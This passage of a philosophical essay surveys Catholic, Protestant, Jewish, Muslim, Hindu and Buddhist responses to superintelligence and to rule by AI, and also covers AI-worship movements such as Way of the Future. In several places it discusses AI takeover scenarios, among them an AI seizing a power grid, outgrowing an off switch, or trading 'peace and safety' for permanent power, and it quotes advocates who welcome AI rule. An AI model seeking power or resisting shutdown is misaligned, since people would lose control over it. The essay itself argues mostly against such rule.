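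God and the AI in C2 also differ on consent. The Council of Trent, which set out Catholic doctrine in answer to the Protestant reformers, taught in 1547 that people can refuse God's grace, whereas the AI took power without giving anyone the option to refuse its rule.

A defender of AI rule could object that people can't cure ageing for themselves either, or at least haven't. If an AI cured it for them, they would again depend on a superior being for something beyond their own powers. But paragraph 110 would still apply, and the cure would not entitle the AI to govern. A better objection is that P1 is about more than grace. Catholics also believe that God governs every event in their lives, and they cannot refuse this governance. To defend this part of God's rule, they need something like Aquinas's view that God made them and works through their own choices.

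### Benanti's architects

Father Benanti advises the Vatican on AI and helped defend Anthropic's right to refuse the Pentagon. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he takes up a subject that Leo leaves out. He fears that people could unintentionally set up a "lifeless authority". He argues that AI must remain a tool and never become a master, and that it would be morally unacceptable to build systems nobody can control or to leave too many critical decisions to them. He thinks nobody should develop superintelligence without clear public consent and a broad scientific consensus that developers can make it safe and controllable. He doesn't say who would have to consent, or whether one country could consent for the rest.

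These conditions apply to building a superintelligence, and Benanti would presumably let the project go ahead if scientists were satisfied and the public agreed. But he thinks people must resist the temptation to give up their agency, so he would have to reject rule by even a benevolent AI, whether it seized power or the public voted for it.

Benanti ends with the hope that people will "remain the architects of our own destiny". This fits poorly with the encyclical, in which Leo begins with people at Babel who tried to be the architects of their own destiny, and criticises self-sufficiency again in paragraph 128. Taken literally, Benanti's phrase would exclude God's plans for people as well as an AI's. That would put him closer to Kahane, who minds being part of someone else's plan, than to the pope.

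He surely doesn't mean that, since he is writing about machines and appeals to people of every creed. The Vatican had already put the idea more carefully in *Antiqua et Nova*, which quotes the Second Vatican Council's teaching that people decide their own destiny "in the sight of God". On this view the decision is theirs, but they don't make it alone, and God will judge it. Paul even calls himself an architect (*architektōn* in Greek) when he tells the Christians of Corinth that he laid the foundation of their church by the grace God had given him.

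So Benanti's phrase fits the encyclical if his architects are like Paul, but not if they are like the builders of Babel. A Catholic who uses the phrase against C1 should add the Council's qualification, because otherwise a defender of AI rule can ask why she lets God plan her life but objects to an AI doing so.

### Whether Leo misunderstands AI

Leo presented the encyclical alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) told the audience that his team finds "evidence of introspection" in AI models. Leo had written in paragraph 99 that AI has no experiences or moral conscience and does not understand what it produces. According to Hale (2026), in *NYT*, The New York Times later reported that Olah had proposed withdrawing from the launch over this issue, and that he and his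 team then lobbied papal advisers to take machine consciousness seriously.

Critics disagree about whether paragraph 99 is the best thing in the encyclical or the worst. The reviewer for First Things, a conservative Catholic in Silicon Valley, calls it the saving grace of an uneven chapter. But he objects that Leo goes on to say AI's imitation of friendship and even love can be "genuinely helpful", although chatbots have drawn some users into psychosis and suicide. He thinks the greatest challenge is a machine that isn't sentient but can manipulate people better than any human could. He suspects Leo avoided this challenge because of his fondness for dialogue, including with Anthropic.

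Mowshowitz thinks the encyclical's central error is its denial that AIs can think, and argues that this leaves Leo with only relatively mundane dangers to discuss. Haggstrom, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, praises the paragraph on who decides AI's morality but agrees with Mowshowitz's criticism of the denial in paragraph 99. He also finds paragraph 99 in tension with paragraph 98, where Leo says that developers "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them, and that how these systems represent and process information remains unknown. If so, it is hard to see how Leo can be sure that the systems understand nothing.

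Haggstrom suspects that paragraph 99 explains why Leo never mentions the danger of a misaligned superintelligence. Someone who thinks AI merely imitates intelligence may assume that it could never challenge humanity's position. That would be a mistake whatever the truth about AI's inner life, because an AI wouldn't need a conscience or a body to take over a power grid, just as a chess program doesn't need to enjoy chess to beat the world champion.

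Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) compares parts of the encyclical to a 2022 AI ethics paper, concerned with biased algorithms and water use. Leo suggests retraining people who lose their jobs to AI, which would help little if AI could do nearly every job. The article also points out that the Vatican had discussed catastrophic risk in *Antiqua et Nova* sixteen months earlier, and that Benanti had written directly about superintelligence. The criticism seems fair. Leo may not have wanted to speculate in a document that Catholics will read for centuries, but the leading companies were already trying to build superintelligence.

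Cusack (2026), in *Reactions to Magnifica Humanitas reveal anxieties of the AI age*, notes that The New York Times thought the encyclical "disappointingly mild" while Forbes read it in almost apocalyptic terms. UnHerd (2026) agreed with Leo about AI but found the encyclical too long and too apologetic, and wanted more of the Catholic tradition's account of how the human intellect grasps what things are. Haggstrom adds that AI very likely wrote large parts of the text, which warns about the moral influence of a few companies, and that Claude is the most likely candidate.

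Some Catholics are friendlier to the industry. The theologian Camosy (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think* that many people at the AI labs share the Church's vision of humanity. At least one Catholic writer has made a case for AI.

Leo's case against rule by AI would mostly hold even if he were wrong about AI minds. If a superintelligence were conscious, a few people might still have chosen its values, and its technical power would not give it a right to govern. The same error would weaken Benanti's case more, because he calls AI lifeless and wants the law always to treat it as an object. One reader commented on his essay that this would condemn superintelligent beings to eternal slavery. If such beings could suffer, the reader would have a strong case for giving them some rights, but people could free them without making them rulers.

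In Engelsberg Ideas' *What the Vatican gets right, and wrong, about AI*, Joshua Treviño, an Orthodox Christian, predicts that an AI will eventually make a plausible claim to be conscious, and he expects this to weaken the Vatican's arguments against AI minds. He thinks the Church should have drawn on Christian beliefs about the non-human minds of angels and demons. Aquinas held that the demons kept their natural intelligence when they turned against God, so Catholics who follow him already believe that a mind far more intelligent than ours can be evil.

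Good angels are a harder case, because Aquinas also taught that God governs people partly through them and gives each person a guardian. But Christians think of them as God's messengers, not as rulers in their own right. When John kneels to worship an angel at the end of Revelation, the angel stops him and calls himself a fellow servant. The Letter to the Hebrews says that God did not put angels in charge of the world to come. A Catholic could therefore grant that an AI was conscious, wise and even good, and still deny that these qualities gave it authority over anyone.

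## Protestant, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist responses to superintelligence

Protestants, Jews, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists have no single authority who speaks for them all as the pope speaks for Catholics, so their responses to superintelligence come from individual pastors, rabbis and scholars, who often disagree. Some say that a machine could never be divine, and others that people must not obey one as if it were. Some doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence, while others fear the people who would own it more than the AI itself. Several of these reasons, such as the claim that a machine could never be divine, would not count against an AI that ruled well.

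### The evangelical letter to President Trump

On May 21, 2025, a group of Christian leaders, most of them American evangelicals, wrote to President Trump about AI. In their open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), they tell him America must win the AI race. They want AI that can cure diseases and do other useful work, but oppose building "smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The lead signatories were Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Samuel Rodriguez, who heads a national organisation of Hispanic evangelicals.

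The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity, and its representatives sent the letter to journalists. In *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, Perrigo saw this as a sign of growing ties between religious and AI safety groups. The alliance is a little awkward because the signatories also want AI development to speed up, which would leave less time to learn how to control it. They suggest an advisory council but do not say what America should do if the quickest way to win were to build the kind of machine they oppose.

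An AI that ruled permanently would be beyond human control even if it were kind, so the signatories seem committed to rejecting it. Moore gave a different reason in an interview in Business Report (2025). He thought it dangerous for individuals to take on "godlike powers, to make decisions for the rest of us". Engineers who built a ruler for humanity without asking anyone would be taking on such powers, however well the AI behaved.

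The signatories also tell Trump that he leads the world "by Divine Providence". A defender of AI rule might ask why God could not also bring an AI to power. The signatories could answer that Americans elected Trump and that his term will end.

### Christians who doubt the forecasts

In early September 2026, a leading researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The British Christian newspaper Evangelicals Now asked scientists and ministers what they thought of such warnings and reported their answers in *AI takeover*.

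Gavin Merrifield, who runs Christians in Science, was cynical about companies that call for caution just as their investments look shaky, though he agrees that AI "potentially endangers much". He may be right about their motives, but a self-interested warning can still be true and worth acting on. The Baptist theologian Russell Moore (2026) takes this view in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*. He points out that the heads of the most influential AI companies agree that their systems are almost beyond human control, and asks why no one cares.

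The biophysicist David Watts calls the inevitability of superintelligence a myth that depends on materialism, the view that everything, including the mind, is made of matter. Many people who fear superintelligence also deny that it is inevitable, which is why they campaign to stop it. If materialism is false, perhaps no machine can have a mind like ours, but a machine might still outwit us. In July a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and the agents were a problem whether or not they had minds.

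Watts also argues that machines need electricity and people do not, since humanity survived for millennia without it. It did, but only about a billion people were alive in 1800, and most of today's more than eight billion depend on electricity for water and food. If superintelligent robots did exist, Watts thinks they would have learned selfishness from the internet and would probably split into factions that threatened to destroy one another. People might survive this, but they would not be living under anything like a benevolent God.

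John Wyatt, of the AI Christian Partnership, finds talk of human extinction overblown, but he expects that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister, also puts much of the blame on human beings, who in his view have used technology since the Tower of Babel to seek fame, fortune and security apart from God. The Baptist minister Mike Jackson also draws a comparison with Babel, but he finds hope in the story because God still had plans for humanity afterwards.

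If human sin is the main danger, a defender of AI rule could reply that people need a sinless ruler. But Watts has already suggested that an AI trained on what people write would pick up their faults. Some of those faults might be removable, though the people removing them would be sinners too.

### Idols that people end up serving

Other Christians accept that a superintelligence may be possible but deny that it could ever be like God. *Superintelligence May Be Smart, but it Will Never Be Divine* argues that only a God who exists outside time can fully understand the present, because what an event means depends partly on its consequences. Suppose a woman loses her job in March and by December is glad she did, because she has found a better one. God would have known in March that she would be glad, while an AI could only have guessed.

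This is a good reason to trust God's hidden purposes more than an AI's, but a poor reason to keep AI out of government, because human ministers cannot see the future either. Open theists could not use the argument about free choices, since they think even God does not know for certain how people will choose.

The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues that AI cannot become conscious in the way humans are, and warns that the technology has revived an ancient urge "to play God" (Christian Daily International, *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*, 2026). His warning is about the people who make AI, so it would apply even if they never succeeded.

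Many Christian writers worry more about how people will treat AI than about what AI is. In *Religion And Rogue AI* (religionprof, 2026), the New Testament scholar James McGrath's main fear is that people will treat the work of their own hands as divine, rather than that AI will become sentient and rebel. An essay in Christianity Today (2025) compares artificial general intelligence to the golden calf, the idol that the Israelites made while Moses was on Mount Sinai. The essay argues that people want certainty from AI and will not get it, because only God is unchanging.

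A writer for The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, adds an idea from Ivan Illich, an Austrian priest and social critic. Illich thought that once a tool grows past a certain point, people stop using it and begin to serve it. Cars were one of his examples. He estimated in the 1970s that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving his car and earning the money to pay for it in order to travel 7,500 miles, or less than five miles an hour.

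People in Illich's example depend on cars but do not worship or obey them. His idea therefore fits gradual disempowerment, in which people come to depend on AI systems without ever choosing a ruler, better than it fits a machine that seizes power. The biblical ban on idols does not obviously cover gradual disempowerment, since a family can need two cars without putting either in God's place.

### Refusing to hand over responsibility

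N. T. Wright, a New Testament scholar and former bishop of Durham, has come close to answering the people at AI companies who favour handover, though he was replying to a woman in Washington, D.C. She had written to his podcast because she feared that superintelligence could end humanity, and wondered whether her faith was too weak. In The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (December 1, 2026), he says that God made human beings in his image and gave them responsibility for his world. If AI offers to do it all for them, he said, "then I think, as a Christian, I want to say no."

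Wright would object even to an AI that governed perfectly and that nobody worshipped, because he thinks governing is part of what God made people for. A father who hires an excellent nanny may be doing his children a favour, but if he leaves them entirely to her and never sees them again, he has failed them even if they are happy. His objection counts directly against C1, the conclusion that some AI rule would take nothing of value from people. It has no force for someone who does not believe that God gave people this job, though she might reach a similar view by valuing self-determination.

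Wright has not said how much people may delegate. He describes human responsibility as starting with prayer for the world and extending to wise leadership and decisions. That view would allow an AI to advise a health minister, but probably not to replace her.

Wright also tried to reassure the listener by saying that the Cold War had frightened people in a similar way, and that the great powers agreed to prevent a nuclear war. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a superintelligent AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, could have its own plans and resist a treaty. He added that God limits the harm that sinful people can do to the world. Wright still thought Christians had a part to play, and he asked them to pray that leaders would use technology wisely. This is close to the advice to trust God and tie up one's camel.

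### Revelation and the Antichrist

Some American pastors think the Bible predicts AI. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Hutchinson began with the book of Revelation and told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God." In roughly fifty years of preaching, he has never heard so much anxiety about anything, including wars and the economy. He thinks when people outside the church predict doom, others conclude that the preacher must have been right.

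Christians who read Revelation as a forecast usually expect a final enemy of Christ, the Antichrist, to rule the world for a time. In the Bible, the word appears only in the letters of John, who says that many antichrists have already come. Revelation describes a beast that makes war on God's people, and a second beast that stops anyone without the first one's mark from buying or selling. In a letter to the Thessalonians, Paul expects a "man of lawlessness" who will sit in God's temple and claim to be God.

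When his co-host asked whether the Antichrist could be an algorithm, Wright called the subject "a very American question". He connected it with dispensationalism, a system that divides history into stages and draws a timetable of the last days from biblical prophecy. Its best-known founder, John Nelson Darby, was an Anglo-Irish preacher, but Wright was talking about its followers today, and said that Britain has almost none.

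A believer who expects the Antichrist to arrive with gifts cannot take much comfort from an AI's good behaviour. If the AI cured cancer, she might think a deceiver would do the same. People who excuse everything an AI does by appealing to its hidden reasons hold the opposite view but have the same problem, because neither side would let the AI's conduct change its mind. The first letter of John offers a different test, whether a spirit confesses that Jesus Christ has come in the flesh, but a chatbot would say this if asked.

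The investor Peter Thiel, who has lectured on the Antichrist in Oxford and San Francisco, uses the idea against people who want to restrain technology. He has suggested that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science. His examples of the type have included the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Thiel argues that people who are terrified of nuclear war, climate change or AI will accept a world government that promises to protect them, and he cites Paul's warning that destruction will come when people are saying "peace and safety". He thinks nobody could escape such a government, and that it might last for ever.

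Thiel is right that fear can make people give up their freedom, but countries can restrain a technology without forming a single state, as they did when they signed treaties on nuclear weapons. Another difficulty is that Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and police forces. A world ruler who wanted to control all buying and selling would find such tools useful. The columnist Ross Douthat put a version of this objection to him in 2025.

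Thiel and Hutchinson disagree about which people or machines to fear, but Thiel's reason for fearing a world government applies equally to an AI. A superintelligence that offered to protect everyone from war and rival AIs in return for permanent power would also be promising peace and safety. Anyone who accepts Thiel's argument should therefore reject C1, even if they also want AI companies to build as fast as they can.

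### Babel and the golem in Jewish writing

In *The Netziv’s Warning About ChatGPT and AI’s Future*, the Orthodox rabbi Yair Hoffman (2026) reads the story of Babel as a warning about concentrated power. He follows Naftali Tzvi Yehuda Berlin, a nineteenth-century scholar known as the Netziv, who thought the builders sinned by wanting everyone to live "under one authority and one way of thinking". On this reading, God scattered them to restore the variety they had tried to destroy. Hoffman sees the same danger in AI if a few companies or governments can use it to shape what billions of people think.

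In his commentary, the Netziv adds coercion to the story of Babel, and one of Hoffman's readers objected that it is not in the Bible. The reader also thought ChatGPT was the opposite of Babel, since it gives different people different answers and cannot make anyone obey. That is a fair defence of a chatbot, but it would not work for a superintelligence that governed everyone, because all of humanity would then be under one authority.

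A believer can also use the Netziv's reading to argue against P2. God rules everyone too, but in this story he uses his power to prevent a single government on earth and leaves people to form many. An AI ruler might protect small nations and unpopular opinions, but it could not let people live under a different government without giving up some of its power.

Another reader was not afraid of AI, because AI does not run the world and "we all know who" does. Trust in God made this reader calmer about AI but did not make AI seem more like God. A third reader expected robots to serve Jews while they study Torah in the age of the Messiah, and cited Rabbi Shimon bar Yochai's teaching in the Talmud that others will do Israel's work when Israel does God's will. Shimon bar Yochai seems to have looked forward to a world in which work is no longer necessary, though the evangelical leaders had told Trump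 that virtually all religious traditions warn against one.

Hoffman thinks trust is not enough and that people should also respond to AI with prayer, international cooperation and practical safeguards. The comparison is with Jacob, who prayed, sent gifts and prepared to fight when he heard that his brother Esau was coming to meet him with four hundred men.

Rabbi Eliezer Simcha Weiss, who represents Israel's Chief Rabbinate at the Vatican, urged the Church to think of AI less like Babel and more like the golem, according to the rabbinic podcast Not In Heaven. The golem is an artificial man that Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, the Maharal, is supposed to have made in the sixteenth century. In *The Illusion of Algor-Ethics* (The Times of Israel, 2026), Weiss recalls that he began his talks on AI at the Vatican with the golem.

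Michael Knopf compares AI to the golem, which the Maharal made to protect his community. The Maharal knew that it could become dangerous, so he wrote *emet*, "truth", on its forehead. Erasing the first letter would leave *met*, "dead", and the golem would collapse. Knopf thinks that people have now made a golem without any way to reverse it, and without deciding who would have the right to do so.

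An off switch might not be enough. In a version of the legend that Jacob Grimm published in 1808, the golem grows every day until its maker can no longer reach the letter on its forehead. He gets it to bend down by telling it to pull off his boots, and then rubs out the letter. The golem turns back into clay, falls and crushes him. A superintelligence might also outgrow its makers, and it would be less likely to be tricked into letting them switch it off.

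In the Talmud, a rabbi speaks to an artificial man, or golem, that Rava has made, and exposes it when it doesn't answer. The golem legend is a good warning about power that people cannot take back, but because the golem gives no advice, it is little help in thinking about a machine whose advice is better than a rabbi's. *Autonomy, Automatons, Golems, and Dybbuks* adds another model from Jewish folklore, the dybbuk, the spirit of a dead person that enters a living one and speaks through him. The dybbuk is closer to an AI that guides people from within by shaping what they think and want.

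Rabbi Efrem Goldberg (2026), in *The Pope, the President, and the Jewish View of AI*, thinks AI can help people believe in God. He builds on the Chafetz Chaim, a rabbi who died in 1933 and saw new inventions as aids to faith. For the Chafetz Chaim, the telescope showed how God could see people from far away, and the telephone showed how God could hear their prayers. Goldberg adds that if an AI can give personal answers to huge numbers of people at once, God can surely know and guide each of them.

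Goldberg therefore accepts that AI resembles God in a way that matters to providence, but he insists that technology must never become "our master". These positions are consistent because his argument goes from the lesser to the greater and does not work in reverse. If a child can lift a chair, her father surely can, but his ability to carry a piano is no evidence that she can carry one. Likewise, God's fitness to rule is no evidence that an AI is fit to rule. Goldberg also has a more direct reason for keeping AI as a servant, which is that it does not love, does not care and has no obligations to people. A defender of AI rule would have to show that this could change, or that a ruler does not need these qualities.

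In *The Golden Calf and the Glowing Screen*, Craig Frank, a writer and not a rabbi, finds "idolatry-by-delegation" in the story of the calf. The Israelites had lost sight of Moses and wanted something visible to lead them. Frank thinks the calf gave them certainty and something else to blame. When Moses demands an explanation, his brother Aaron says that he threw the gold into the fire "and out came this calf". Frank thinks AI now gives people the same two things. His examples include a hospital that lets software decide which patients to treat first and later finds that the software ignored some people's pain.

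Frank would let people use AI but not obey it. He wants anyone who follows an AI's recommendation to explain why in plain language, and anyone affected by it to have a right of appeal. An AI ruler might allow appeals and judge them fairly, but if its rule were permanent, the final appeal would always be to the AI.

### Mercy and accountability in Muslim thought

The most direct Muslim objection to a godlike AI is the prohibition of *shirk*, which means treating anything as God's partner. This would rule out worshipping an AI, and many Muslims would extend it to absolute obedience. It would not by itself stop them from using an AI's advice. In 2023 Mohammad Ghotbi, the head of a technology organisation in the Iranian holy city of Qom, said that robots could not replace senior clerics but might help them issue a fatwa, or legal opinion, in five hours instead of fifty days. The cleric would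 still be responsible for the opinion.

Yasir Qadhi, who chairs a council of Islamic legal scholars in North America, joined Father Benanti and Rabbi Lau-Lavie in writing the Deseret News article that defends Anthropic's right to refuse the Pentagon. They also argue that if a machine decides whom to kill, the killing still has moral weight, but nobody bears it. They write that soldiers hesitate because they have to live with what they have done, while a machine is "incapable of remorse, mercy or moral accountability".

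One of the three wrote from a shelter while AI-enabled defences helped keep him alive, so they do not oppose every military use of AI. But a ruler, unlike a system that shoots down rockets, has to show mercy, whether in pardoning a prisoner or in deciding how to treat a defeated enemy. All but one of the Qur'an's 114 chapters open by calling God merciful, and a Muslim could reasonably count mercy among the qualities that make God's rule acceptable. An AI might spare people reliably without feeling anything. That might not matter to a prisoner it pardoned, but it is hard to say whether sparing people this way counts as mercy.

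The three writers also have limited trust in companies and governments. They would support a state that stopped a company from breaking God's laws, and a company that refused a state's demand to break them. They also warn that lawful surveillance can still be wrong. In Islam, God sees everything a person does, but Qadhi evidently does not conclude that a government may use AI to do the same.

Muslims have their own version of the Antichrist, the *Dajjal*, whose story is even closer to that of a benevolent AI ruler. In a hadith collected by the ninth-century scholar Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj, the Dajjal orders the sky to rain and the earth to grow crops for people who believe in him. Their animals come home fat and full of milk, while people who reject him wake up with nothing. According to other hadiths, Muslims will recognise him because he has one bad eye and their Lord does not. A believer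 who takes these stories to heart would not accept prosperity as proof that a ruler was good, and would have a reason to ask what happened to the people who rejected that ruler.

### Sacred machines in Hinduism

Jews, Christians and Muslims often object that an AI cannot be divine because people made it. Many Hindus would find this unconvincing, because craftsmen carve the images in Hindu temples and priests then perform a ceremony to invite a god to be present in them. During the festival of Ayudha Puja, people also honour their work tools, and may put flowers on a car or computer.

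James Rachels assumed that worship involves a promise of unlimited obedience, but Hindus who revere and decorate their computers during Ayudha Puja do not feel bound to obey them. A Hindu could therefore see something sacred in a superintelligence and still refuse to let it govern.

An AI might also be an avatar, a form in which a god comes down to earth. In the *Bhagavad Gita*, Krishna says that he comes whenever right conduct declines. The decision is his, so engineers could not produce an avatar by building a clever enough machine. It is harder to rule out Vishnu choosing to appear as a machine, since he has already come as a fish and a boar. Believers would still need a way to tell a real avatar from a product whose maker calls it one.

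In 2023 several developers released chatbots that answered questions in Krishna's voice, and journalists found that some of them said killing in the name of duty was acceptable. Krishna does tell Arjuna to fight in the *Gita*, but Arjuna is a warrior on a battlefield, and Krishna leaves the decision to him. The chatbots presented strangers' opinions about other people's lives as if they had Krishna's authority.

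Swami Sarvapriyananda, who leads the Vedanta Society of New York, gives a philosophical reason to doubt that an AI could be a person. He teaches Advaita Vedanta, a school in which consciousness is the one ultimate reality and the mind is only an instrument. On this view, a machine might do everything the mind does and still not be conscious. That would matter a great deal to someone who wanted a ruler that cared about her. But it gives no reason to expect superintelligence to fail, since intelligence belongs to the mind, which machines could copy.

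### Buddhist views of superior beings

Early Buddhist texts describe a being far above humans, Great Brahma, who mistakes himself for God. He lives for ages, has immense power, and believes he created the world. In one story, a monk asks him where the elements come to an end. Brahma replies only that he is the all-powerful, all-seeing lord. When the monk keeps asking, Brahma takes him aside and admits that he does not know, but did not want to say so in front of the other gods. He tells the monk to ask the Buddha.

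Someone brought up on this story would not be surprised by a superintelligence that knew a vast amount and pretended to know the rest, and would have no reason to think that a superior being had a right to rule her. The argument from religious acceptance starts from belief in a creator who governs the world, so it does not apply to most Buddhists. A different argument might apply, since Buddhists accept guidance from beings wiser than themselves.

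In 2022 a group of researchers including the Buddhist scholar Thomas Doctor proposed that AI designers could learn from the vow of a bodhisattva, someone who seeks enlightenment for the sake of all living things. They thought a mind becomes more intelligent as it cares about more beings. An AI built on this model would be much more attractive than one built to please its customers. But the vow is a promise to help others towards awakening, and a bodhisattva can keep it without having power over them.

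The philosopher Peter Hershock, who works on Buddhism and technology, argues that people who get better at getting what they want also get better at wanting, so they are never satisfied. This is a reason to be wary of even a very kind AI. A system that met every desire as it arose would strengthen the craving that Buddhists regard as the source of suffering, and so make Buddhist practice harder.

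A wiser AI might see this and teach Mara to want less. Many Buddhists would still say that it could not do the work for her, citing the *Dhammapada*'s teaching that people must make the effort themselves because buddhas only show the way. Shinran would have disagreed, since he relied on Amida's vow rather than his own effort, but he would not have accepted an AI's promise to look after people's health and income as a substitute for that vow.

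### Religious advisers to AI companies

AI companies have begun to ask religious people for help with moral questions about AI. Executives told the Associated Press that these questions cannot be answered in laboratories alone, according to PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026). Anthropic reported in May 2026 that it had consulted scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than fifteen religious and cross-cultural groups about Claude, and that the conversations might influence later versions of Claude's constitution.

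Robert Maginnis, a conservative Christian writer, doubts that such advice gives believers much control. In The Patriot Post's *Who Will Write the Theology of the AI Age?* (2026), he recounts a talk with Greg Cootsona, the executive director of AI & Faith. Cootsona found Anthropic's people earnest but was not sure how much religious counsel would change what Claude does. Maginnis concludes that the company alone decides which convictions end up in the product. He thinks Christians don't need a theology from Silicon Valley because God has already given them his word.

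Maginnis is right that Anthropic makes the final decision. A bishop who advises the company can resign if it ignores him, but he cannot overrule it. Maginnis's appeal to the Bible does not settle what an AI should say, though, because Christians disagree about what the Bible teaches, and someone at the company would have to choose between them or have the model report the disagreement. The anthropologist Webb Keane, whom Maginnis also cites, argues that if developers take moral rules out of the traditions that give them meaning, they may favour some religions and distort others. "Obey God rather than men" might become a general rule to obey whoever is wisest, which the apostles did not mean.

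Rabbi Joseph Potasnik of the New York Board of Rabbis urged caution at the first gathering of the Faith-AI Covenant, an initiative whose supporters think religious communities have something to teach AI companies. Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026) reports that Jewish thinkers are asking whether a rabbi may use AI to write a sermon, which DZ Kalman of the Shalom Hartman Institute strongly opposes, and whether a chatbot could be a *havruta*, the partner with whom a Jew studies a text. A study partner is there to argue with and has no authority, so a believer could accept an AI in that role and still object if it started giving rulings.

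Advice about Claude's values also does not settle how much power Claude or any other AI should have. If religious advisers made an AI more honest and compassionate, P3 would become a little more plausible, and believers might be more willing to trust the AI. But Wright would still want to refuse if it offered to take over.

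## Believers and new movements that welcome a godlike AI

N. T. Wright would refuse an AI that offered to run the world, but a few people have said they would welcome one. Others call AI a god without asking it to govern, and some Christians think God wants people to build it. These attitudes are easy to confuse. C1 and C2 are about accepting a being's rule, and a person might worship a being or follow its advice without accepting its rule.

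### Way of the Future

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015. He dedicated it to "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence", according to Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). In a 2017 interview with *Wired*, he said that AI would "effectively be a god", because he didn't know what else to call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* also quotes him as saying that this god would not make lightning or cause hurricanes. Levandowski called AI a god because of its intelligence, but intelligence alone doesn't show whether it would be good.

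The church wanted "a peaceful and respectful transition of who is in charge of the planet". Its own statement, quoted in HillFaith's *Artificial Intelligence Church Founder Removes God From His Driver-less Cars Vision*, describes a change from people to "people + 'machines'", so humans would apparently keep some control, although Eternity News' *One robot to rule us all* describes the transition as one from people to machines. Humans might not keep much control, since Business Insider's *Ex-Google executive Anthony Levandowski is founding a church* reports that Levandowski hoped the AI would think, "Humans should still have rights, even though I'm in charge". Humans could lose rights that depended on the AI's goodwill if it changed its mind.

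Levandowski argued that humans run the planet because they are smarter than other animals, so something much smarter than humans will eventually run it. He thought people couldn't prevent this but could influence how the AI treats them. Gizmodo reported that he asked whether people would rather be pets or livestock. He pointed out that people look after their pets but dislike an animal that bites, so he wanted people to raise the AI well rather than fight it. His church also thought it might be important for machines to see who had been friendly to their cause.

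Both steps of the comparison with animals are weak. People can still decide not to build a superintelligence, whereas cows had no say in whether anyone created human beings. Being friendly may not help much either, since people eat pigs, which are friendly and clever. If an AI treated people well only because they had helped it to power, its rule would not be benevolent.

Levandowski thinks people will lose control to a superior AI whatever they do, and he wants good terms. He doesn't argue that they lose nothing under a superior ruler, as P1 says of believers in God. In EARS's *The Way of the Future is now a thing of the past*, the religion scholar R. Anthony Buck finds that Levandowski's church offered no hope of eternal bliss and aimed only to keep AI from making life on earth a hell. This attitude is closer to al-Ghazali's advice to put up with an unqualified ruler than to the psalmist's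 request that God search his heart.

Levandowski had planned a gospel called "The Manual" and public ceremonies, but Buck writes that the church had no buildings and no services in the traditional sense. Buck also asks how anyone could pray to a god that does not exist yet. Levandowski dissolved the church at the end of 2020, a few months after a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets from Google. Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021. According to Futurism's *Artificial Intelligence-Worshipping Church Officially Shuts Down*, Levandowski gave the church's funds, just over $175,000, to the NAACP's legal defence fund and still supported the church's mission.

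Levandowski revived the church in November 2023. In CathNews' *Former Google engineer's AI church* (2023), he says that people are creating things that can "see everything, be everywhere, know everything" and may guide us as a god would. He also wanted more people to have a voice in how AI is used. This is a much more modest proposal than his 2017 one, because people who have a say over their guide are not living under its rule. He may have changed his mind or chosen milder words.

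Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, thinks Way of the Future has had less influence than "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment from the internet forum LessWrong. In it, a future AI aims to do as much good as possible, and therefore to exist as soon as possible. To make people hurry, it tortures anyone who heard about it and did not help to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, banned discussion of the idea because it had distressed some readers. Calling this a religion is a stretch, but it shows why a believer should ask what an AI's benevolence consists of, since an AI that cared only about the total amount of good might be terrible to some of the people it ruled.

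### AGI House and the Second Coming

Jeremy Nixon helped found AGI House, a San Francisco house where AI researchers live and meet. On the day Pope Leo XIV presented his encyclical, Nixon and his friends gathered there to discuss it. He told Cade Metz of The New York Times that AI would soon cure diseases and achieve what many religions claim their gods can do. Metz (2026), in *At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo’s warnings are dismissed*, also quotes him as saying that AI and its capabilities represent "something analogous to the Second Coming". The claim that AI "displaces God" comes from Kaebnick's reply for The Hastings Center and may be a paraphrase, since Metz does not quote Nixon as saying it.

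Nixon doesn't ask to be ruled by AI in any of these remarks. In a longer extract from the article, in New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026), he says that people still control AI and are using it to make money or solve mathematical problems. But he adds that within a decade researchers might build systems that match and even exceed the traits that make us human.

Nixon compares AI with God by what it achieves, and a believer could agree with much of this without thinking that cures give an AI a right to govern. The Second Coming would be a stronger comparison if he meant all of it, because Christians expect Christ to return as judge and king. He seems to mean only that something wonderful is about to arrive.

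Nixon told Metz that he had met a generation of scientists who rejected traditional religion. He and his peers grew up with books such as Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion* and came to see AI as a more real and more powerful alternative to God. P1 is not true of them, since they don't believe in God's rule. Their enthusiasm is poor evidence that trust in God carries over to AI, although it may show that some people who have rejected God still want something like him.

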